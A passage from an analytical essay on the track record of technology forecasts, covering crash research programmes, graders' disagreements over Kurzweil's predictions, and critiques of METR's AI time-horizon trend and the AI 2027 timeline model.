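|---|---|
| Lowest, about the current budget | Never |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
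| Accelerated | 1993 |
| The most that could be spent usefully | 1990 |

The gains shrink as the effort rises. Going from moderate to aggressive effort saves seven years, the next step saves five and the last saves three. The planners recognised that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, no matter how much money there is.

In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration fusion plant by about the end of the century, at an expected cost of about $20 billion over twenty years. Then oil prices fell and a new administration lost interest. By the late 1980s, the fusion budget had dropped below even the level that planners had labelled "never".

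The "never" forecast has come true so far, but this doesn't prove, as fusion's supporters often claim, that low funding is why the country has no fusion power. A sceptic who thought fusion was hopeless would have forecast "never" for every budget. The forecast dates from 1990 to 2005 remain untested because nobody met their funding conditions.

Some later evidence suggests that those dates were too optimistic. Since 2006 the United States, the European Union, China and four other partners have been building ITER, a fusion experiment in France that isn't meant to produce electricity. The partners have committed well over $20 billion. They originally expected to start it up in 2016, and in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. A divided international project is a poor guide to what one determined government could have done, but it shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee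 a schedule. Someone in 1976 might reasonably have given the 1990 date a 10% chance rather than assuming that enough funding would guarantee a power plant by then.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful programmes arguably already had the science they needed. NASA needed bigger rockets and better navigation, but no new laws of physics, and the Japanese memory-chip firms were following a path that American firms had already taken. In 1971, by contrast, nobody understood what makes a cell cancerous. "Cancer" also covers many diseases, so no single event could mark success as the Moon landing did. The US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, largely because fewer people smoke and partly because treatment and screening have improved. This is a great achievement, but nobody could have scheduled it. Even so, in 2003 the head of the National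 Cancer Institute set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

This explanation is more reliable in hindsight than in advance. In 1939 Niels Bohr, one of the leading nuclear physicists, thought making a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction only in December 1942, the same month planners sent Roosevelt the schedule in the table. An outsider at the time could easily have put the project in the same class as a cure for cancer.

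The Manhattan Project coped with this uncertainty by trying several methods at once. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that pessimists go wrong by assuming that every step in developing a technology must work, when engineers can usually replace a step that fails. In the previous section's fusion example, all six tasks had to succeed, and each had an 80% chance, so the plan had a 26% chance overall. Two independent attempts at every task would raise each task's chance to 96% and the plan's to 0.96^6, or about 78%.

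The essay slightly simplifies how the real projects worked. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's scientists found that a gun-type bomb wouldn't work with plutonium, and they switched to a design that squeezes the metal with explosives. In that case a second approach worked where the first had failed. But the uranium plants used three different methods, none of which was good enough alone, so they ended up working partly in sequence, each enriching what another had produced. Apollo's managers studied several ways of reaching the Moon and settled on one in 1962. The calculation also assumes that approaches succeed or fail independently. If every approach to fusion needs a wall material that doesn't exist, funding two of them barely raises the chance of success.

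Japan's two computing programmes are the best comparison because the same ministry ran both within a decade and spent broadly similar sums on them. The memory programme had a product that customers already wanted, and companies that would lose money if they were late. The Fifth Generation project built special machines for logical reasoning. The machines worked, but customers were not already asking for them, and they had to compete with ordinary computers that kept improving. Computers that double in performance every two years become 32 times as fast over a ten-year programme, so a special design needs an initial advantage far greater than that to remain worthwhile at the end. By 1992, cheap general-purpose machines were good enough for most of the work the project was meant to address.

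Japan's Fifth Generation forecast failed at home but influenced some government spending abroad. American and British officials took it seriously and launched large computing programmes of their own, partly in response.

The deadlines mattered less than who was paying and for how long. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had one customer, who wanted the result for war or prestige and hardly cared about profit. Neither customer abandoned the project when costs rose, and the bomb cost five times its estimate. The fusion planners depended on Congress, which wanted cheap energy and lost interest in fusion when oil became cheap again.

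### Why famous projects are a biased sample

Many people, including Goertzel, have cited the Manhattan Project to argue for a crash programme of their own, but nobody cites the Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion programme as a model. The United States spent about fifteen years and $1 billion on that programme trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, and Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, two months before he announced the goal of a Moon landing. In 1980 Congress created a corporation to produce synthetic fuel from coal and shale, with a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. It fell far short of that target and closed in 1986.

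This kind of forgetting could make ambitious programmes seem more successful than they are. Suppose that governments launch 100 of them and 20 succeed. If people remember 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will remember 16 successes and 8 failures, and conclude that such programmes usually work, when only one in five did.

A fairer sample would include every programme that started with a goal and a date, whether or not it succeeded. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects, from dams to computer systems, and finds that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Most of those projects used existing technology, so the figure for new technology is unlikely to be better. But a project that finishes three years late may still have produced its result ten years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived, and Flyvbjerg's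 figures don't measure that.

Governments also seldom fund a programme until experts say that success is within reach, and by then other people are often close behind. This makes programmes look more powerful than they are, since some of the technologies would have arrived soon anyway. Kennedy asked for a goal that the United States had a good chance of reaching before the Soviet Union, and his advisers recommended the Moon over less ambitious goals partly because both countries would have to build a new rocket for it. A donor can't learn much from such cases about what a crash programme would do for a technology that nobody yet knows how to build.

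## How dated technology predictions have turned out

Several people have graded Kurzweil's predictions, and their scores range from 7% to 94%. Most of the predictions come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes everyday life in 2009, 2019 and later years.

### Who graded Kurzweil, and how

Kurzweil has scored his own predictions for 2009 twice. In early 2010 he counted 108 of them in one of his books and judged 102 correct or "essentially correct", which is 94%. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions in the same book and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the 12 as successes because he expected them to come true within a year or two, which gave him a success rate of 86%. He didn't mark any of the 26 predictions in the chapter on computers as wrong.

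Another futurist, in *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, finds these verdicts "essentially sound" and reports a similar self-assessment that rated 66% of forecasts correct and 22% essentially correct.

Armstrong wanted judges with less at stake, so he asked nine volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how he split the predictions into 172 statements and gave the volunteers a randomly ordered list. They rated each statement they judged as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide, and could stop when they liked. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 43% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a separate group of volunteers rated 30% true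 and 57% false, but their result is less reliable because they didn't work from a randomised list.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements, and 24 of the volunteers judged every statement. Half of the judgements were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and they marked all five false. One of these predicted that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

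The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had repeated the 86% figure and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions in support. Luu graded that list and found that four of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct.

| Who judged | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
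| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 43% |
| The separate group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59, for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% mostly cover different predictions. Kurzweil graded only his predictions for 2009, while Luu used Wikipedia's list, which included many for 2019 and some from other books. Luu's score is closer to the 12% of judgements of the 2019 predictions that were simply "true". But Armstrong's first panel and Kurzweil graded the same chapter of the same book, and their scores still differed by 43 percentage points.

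### Why the same prediction gets different scores

Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting. Take three of Kurzweil's predictions:

- **Roads, for 2009:** intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, though local roads are still mostly conventional.
- **Displays, for 2009:** computers with high-resolution displays come in the sizes of rings, pins, credit cards and thin books.
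- **Algorithms, for 2019:** "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use." (A genetic algorithm improves a solution by random variation and selection.)

The table scores them under four rules. The last rule gives no credit for near misses.

| Prediction | All or nothing | Each part counts | Each part counts, and so do near misses | Parts already true in 1999 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
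| Roads | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Displays | 0 of 1 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Algorithms | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 0% | 38% | 50% | 17% |

One of Armstrong's assessors split the roads prediction this way, marking the first half false and the second half true. Giving credit for the second half seems generous, since it predicted only that ordinary roads would not change. The near miss in the second row is the iPod nano, a music player that Kurzweil describes as not much larger than a credit card. He calls the whole prediction essentially correct, but Luu rejects it because only the book-sized computers existed.

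Luu's all-or-nothing rule is too harsh on Kurzweil's prediction in the third row. By 2019 hundreds of millions of people were using speech recognition and machine translation based on neural networks, which few would have expected in 1999. Luu marks the prediction wrong because genetic algorithms weren't also in wide use. That grade fits the prediction's wording, but it gives Kurzweil no credit for the part about neural networks, which may be the best prediction on the list.

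Splitting a forecast into separately graded predictions can lower a forecaster's score as well as raise it. If three predictions depend on a fourth, an error in the fourth counts as four misses when a grader scores them separately and as one when a grader treats them as a block. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that somebody could predict computer speed for each of 1,000 successive minutes, and nearly all of the predictions would succeed or fail together.

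Vague words make predictions as hard to judge as compound sentences do. Kurzweil seems to call a technology common once it is on sale. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence includes a jacket with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. He marks this correct because makers of camera sensors stack their chips, though he also quotes a forecast that chips with the newer kind of vertical wiring would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

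Kurzweil can be generous in grading his own predictions, even when he gave a number. He predicted that idle computers on the internet would together match the brain's computing capacity, which he puts at 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second. He marks this prediction correct, although the largest such project he cites ran at 3.9 petaflops, about a fifth of that capacity.

The volunteers may have erred in the other direction, for instance by not knowing about products that already existed. Someone could measure this kind of bias by showing half the judges each prediction and the other half its opposite. If judges marked as true 60% of statements that a technology would be common and 60% of statements that it wouldn't, they would be too lenient. Nobody seems to have tried this on Kurzweil's predictions.

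In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, makes a different complaint, that many of Kurzweil's successful predictions were already true when he made them. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to embed in clothes and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If he only meant that people would carry smartphones, some of the audience probably had one already. Kurzweil's admirers also credit him with foreseeing in 1990 that the public would use online networks for information and shopping, but the French were using almost three million terminals for such things by 1987.

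Rennie accepts that a prediction can be right without being original. But a grader who excludes obvious predictions has to decide what was obvious at the time, which is difficult in hindsight. Of the predictions for 2019, Armstrong's volunteers rated as most accurate the one that the human underclass would still be an issue. It looks trivial now, but Armstrong defends it, arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes.

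Luu also objects to how Armstrong added up the votes. Some volunteers skipped statements, so the share of "true" votes isn't the same as the share of true statements. When Luu averaged the votes on each statement, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". The objection is fair, but averaging is a harsh test, because a few dissenters can pull a statement out of the top category. "True" was the most common answer for 14 of the statements, or 13%, which is close to the 12% share Luu criticises.

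### Errors in the curve and errors in its use

Kurzweil makes predictions by extending the curve of a quantity such as computing per dollar, then guessing what people will do with it. It helps to grade the two steps separately.

Kurzweil's curve was fairly accurate for 2009. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. By then a graphics card with a peak speed of 0.9 trillion cost about $500, which left $500 for the rest of the computer. Luu declines to score this prediction because peak speed is a poor measure of how fast most programs run. That is true, but even a tenfold error would have been small for a ten-year forecast of something that doubles every year or so.

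The curve did much worse for 2019. Kurzweil predicted that $4,000 in 1999 money would buy 20 quadrillion calculations per second. That sum was worth about $6,100 in 2019, enough for a computer with four of the best gaming graphics cards. Together the cards could do about 55 trillion calculations per second, or perhaps 430 trillion at the low precision that neural networks can use. The prediction was roughly 50 to 400 times too high. At the sixteen months per doubling that Kurzweil now reports, that is a delay of about seven to eleven years. So part of the drop in his score between 2009 and 2019 probably comes from the extrapolation itself.

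Many other predictions failed at the second step. Kurzweil expected people to create most text in 2009 by dictating it. Dictation software for phones became popular at the very end of that year, but most people went on typing. Kurzweil marks this prediction partially correct. Patrick Dixon, another futurist whom Luu graded, was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper. He concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people had little use for more than one or two.

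Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely in 2019. This was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020, when a pandemic stopped people from meeting in person. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet face to face, so no curve of computing power could have shown when the change would happen.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the 2009 results that Kurzweil's model deserves more attention than his judgement. They consider 42% accuracy impressive for predictions that were often quite specific, but think his inflated self-assessment shows that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes. The later results support their criticism of his judgement but also count against the model, which was on course after ten years and about a decade behind after twenty.

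### Whether it matters that a prediction is late

Kurzweil's main defence is that his predictions are late rather than wrong. He has bet the software pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, a machine fails the test that year and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct, since his critics usually say he is off by decades or centuries.

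Measuring the error in years works well for some predictions. Kurzweil expected the best supercomputer of 2009 to reach 20 petaflops, a claim one critic called "laughably wrong". The fastest machine that year reached between one and two petaflops, so he was off by a factor of more than ten. But IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of 20 petaflops in 2012, only three years after his date. To someone who had doubted that such a machine was possible at all, his prediction was close to right.

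Kurzweil says he began to study trends because most inventions fail because their inventors launch them too early or too late. But an inventor who relied on his date for driverless cars or translating telephones would have launched much too early.

Allowing for lateness without setting a limit also guarantees that the score will improve over time, because most of Kurzweil's predictions will stay true once they have come true. To test the defence, someone has to say in advance how late the predictions will be. If Kurzweil is always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true in 2029. If progress instead takes twice as long as he thinks, they should mostly be true in 2039. Both versions imply that his predictions for 2009 would be true by 2019, so grading those can't show which version is right, but grading the 2019 list again in 2029 could.

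In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029. The predicted date had slipped eighteen years in fifteen, and at that rate the prediction would never come true. Kurzweil had started from a gain of "almost a half a year every year", when the figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

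### Other forecasters and other methods

Kahn thought that simple extrapolation often beat the experts. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the accuracy of each prediction on a five-point scale. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that the panel judged about 45% of the predictions accurate.

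The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a success rate well above 45%. They said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. They called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave each innovation on the main list a chance above 83%. On that reading, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but allows that they may have meant something weaker, since they also said they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

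Nobody asked other experts to rate the same 100 innovations in 1967, or Kurzweil's list in 1999. Without such a comparison, the percentage of predictions that came true is weak evidence of skill or the lack of it. If a forecaster predicts ten events that everyone else gives a 10% chance, and four of them happen, the score is only 40%, but that is four times as many successes as the others expected.

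By contrast, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu explains that Caplan mostly bets against people who expect something dramatic. Such bets are a good way to discourage wild claims, but they will seldom identify a major change before it is already likely.

Luu also graded several other futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and Dixon 10%, while the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew his subject in depth. That may be true, but most of Yegge's predictions covered only the next five to ten years. Luu had also picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, but took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia.

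Studies that compare forecasting methods suggest that accuracy depends on both the method and the time horizon. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only these two had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Both Kurzweil's critics and his admirers can find support in these results, since he uses curves to predict dates and his own judgement to predict events.

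Accuracy also seems to depend on the subject of the forecast. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020. They judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. Kahn and Wiener's best and worst forecasts show much the same pattern.

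Meng and colleagues' study of six energy technologies is probably the fairest comparison of expert forecasts with curve-based ones, because both methods were used to forecast the same costs and both produced a range. The curve-based forecasts were closer to the actual costs overall.

Forecasters have mostly relied on judgement to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala collected such predictions and found no sign that forecasters were converging on a date, and no visible difference between the dates given by experts and non-experts.

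## Extrapolating the measured abilities of AI systems

Since 2025, people forecasting when human-level AI will arrive have been able to use a curve of what AI systems can do, as well as judgement and curves of computing power. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, produced the curve. Kurzweil's critics would ask who chose its points, how large the errors are, and whether the growth will level off, the same questions they asked about his charts.

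### How METR builds its curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR works it out as follows:

1. It assembles tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
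2. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If it can't get a reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.
3. It gives each AI system about six attempts at each task.
4. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

   ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A higher α means a more capable system, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The horizons of the leading systems are plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, and a straight line is drawn through them.

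The curve in step 4 is a logistic function of task length. It isn't an S-curve of progress over time, although the mathematics is the same.

For example, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so the formula gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

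Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, within five years AI systems would be able to do many tasks that take a person a month.

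### How firm the doubling time is

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured the trend again. The table, from METR (2026), gives the doubling time in days, with 95% ranges where METR published them.

| Systems released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

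The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. A forecaster therefore has to choose which period of data to extend, as Kurzweil did in 2001. The shorter periods may reflect a lasting change, but they contain fewer systems.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. This is a mild form of Lanier's complaint about Kurzweil's milestones, but it is much less damaging here because METR publishes its results for others to reanalyse and other tests give similar slopes. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine learning tasks, finds a doubling time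 of 4.8 months (range 3.8 to 5.8).

The horizons of individual systems are much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR leaves out failed human attempts and treats the average human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from only a few people. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since multiplying all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they double. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

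Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, challenge the formula's assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. The two Berkeley statisticians fitted a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than they seem to, because their results are not independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%.

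Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Their own measure of ability, suitably rescaled, followed almost the same line as METR's horizons. But they warn about extrapolating that growth, because the relation between task length and difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than any in the set.

METR concedes much of this. It calls its confidence intervals "still very wide" and says that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Of its 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others would take.

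METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows the effect. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table starts from these figures and shows when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
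|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes this kind of projection more carefully by redrawing the sample of AI systems 10,000 times to get a range of dates. The paper notes that these ranges leave out uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

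The dates in the table are all close together by the standards of long-range forecasting, but they are little help in forecasting 2045. METR's data begin only in 2019, so a forecast for 2045 would extend the line for nearly three times as long as the data cover.

### Where the trend held and where it bent

METR fits an exponential because growth shows no sign of slowing, and because straight-line and hyperbolic curves fitted the data up to March 2025 less well. It doesn't claim to know when growth will level off. It rejects an S-curve because tiny changes in early data produce very different ceilings, a problem that also undermined Modis's forecasts. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

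The curve has a short record as a forecasting tool, with errors in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was about two hours. Progress then exceeded the cautious forecasts. Extending the seven-month trend from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, gives a horizon of just over five hours for February 2026, less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecast "much too conservative".

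Scores on fixed tests are harder to extrapolate than time horizons. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. A score that starts at 5% can double only four times without exceeding 100%, so this curve had to become an S-curve. Because that limit comes from the test's scoring, it doesn't show the limits of AI in mathematics.

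Growth in the supply of computing power has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Someone who had extended the 2023 rate for three years would have expected 216-fold growth, compared with about 16-fold at the new rate.

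The time horizons METR measured grew faster even though growth in chip sales slowed. Developers may have found better ways to use their chips. METR's original report, as quoted in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, suggests that recent training of AI systems to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. If so, the doubling time should eventually lengthen again.

### Tests and real work

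Kurzweil had to infer intelligence from calculations per second. METR's curve avoids that step, but its users still have to infer success at a job from success on short, tidy tasks. METR warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with a day's work. The people METR times are more like new hires than experienced staff, most real work is not scored automatically, and AI systems do worse on messier tasks. In January 2026, METR published a reply by Thomas Kwa to misreadings of the curve.

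*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, works best on automatically scored tasks. AI systems may therefore be improving fastest at the kind of task that METR can most easily measure.

METR tried to correct for this in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The exponential growth continued on some measures, but the systems did worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave some of its own work to six AI systems, including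 the two with the highest scores on its general index of ability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The largest claimed gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared projections of METR's curve with data OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

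Some of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose that 15% of real requests are impossible. A system then needs to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. For a system with GPT-5's curve, that cuts the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5, which would explain only a fivefold gap.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it delays the forecast dates by only 1.8 years if each doubling takes 131 days, or 2.7 years if each takes 196. This assumes that real-world horizons grow as fast as METR's, and Naam's more important claim is that they grow more slowly. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, but four months is a short period from which to estimate a growth rate.

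### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors had a median forecast of 2027, but they presented that date as plausible and published a model to support it. The model estimates when someone will build a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

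One version of the model extends METR's 80% horizon until it reaches the level each forecaster considers sufficient. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They put about 40% of their probability on an exponential and another 40% on a "superexponential", in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The critic titotal, a computational physicist, worked out what the second curve implies. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

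4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. The table compares it with two exponentials.

| Years from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
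| 1 | 49 minutes | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 | 8.8 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 3.75 | 22 hours | 256 hours | Infinite |

The starting point and the target barely affect the date forecast by such a curve. When one reader changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it less than eight months later.

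titotal found little support for choosing this curve. The authors argued, for example, that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one day to two. That may be true of people, but nobody had measured it, and titotal suspects the opposite for AI systems because they have fewer long tasks to learn from. The authors also cited the recent speed-up in METR's data. But titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same 11 points almost equally well, and by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

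Two important numbers also had no error range: the starting horizon and the 10% by which each doubling shrinks. The 10% figure largely determines the date. Another part of the model assumes that AI speeds up its own development. When titotal ran the model backwards, this assumption implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up research by only 3% to 30%.

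The code also didn't match the written description. In the version the authors preferred, the text describes fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, apparently to predict when AI systems will match the best humans. The code uses dates the forecasters chose themselves instead of that fit. titotal first accused the authors of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. A widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model.

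Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He accepted several points, agreed that the graph didn't represent the model, and promised to correct the text. His updated model added an error range to the 10% figure. He still disagreed about method, and the authors said that the version built on METR's curve was simplified and that they preferred the other one. This defence is weak, because the preferred version extends the same curve from a later starting point.

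At the end of 2025 the group published a rebuilt model, which forecast that coding would be fully automated in the early 2030s. Its forecast dates have since moved closer again, and in November 2026 Naam included its latest updates among the forecasts that predict a singularity fairly soon.

The original curve was too steep in its first year. A commenter in tdo's thread read it as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. If its success rate declined with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon was about one hour.

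### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns depends on better tools speeding up work on the next ones, and there is now some direct evidence of this in AI.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's autumn 2026 study of AI development inside Anthropic, for which METR had access to internal data and staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated that Anthropic's systems had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research. On this measure, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, even though the horizon had lagged behind that forecast's curve a year earlier.

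Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who looks only at publicly released systems can argue that ability jumped once in 2026 and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

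A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that progress follows the accelerating curve that titotal criticised. A milestone six years away at the old pace would take three years to reach if the pace doubled once and then stayed constant. If the pace doubled again a year later, the milestone would take two years in total.

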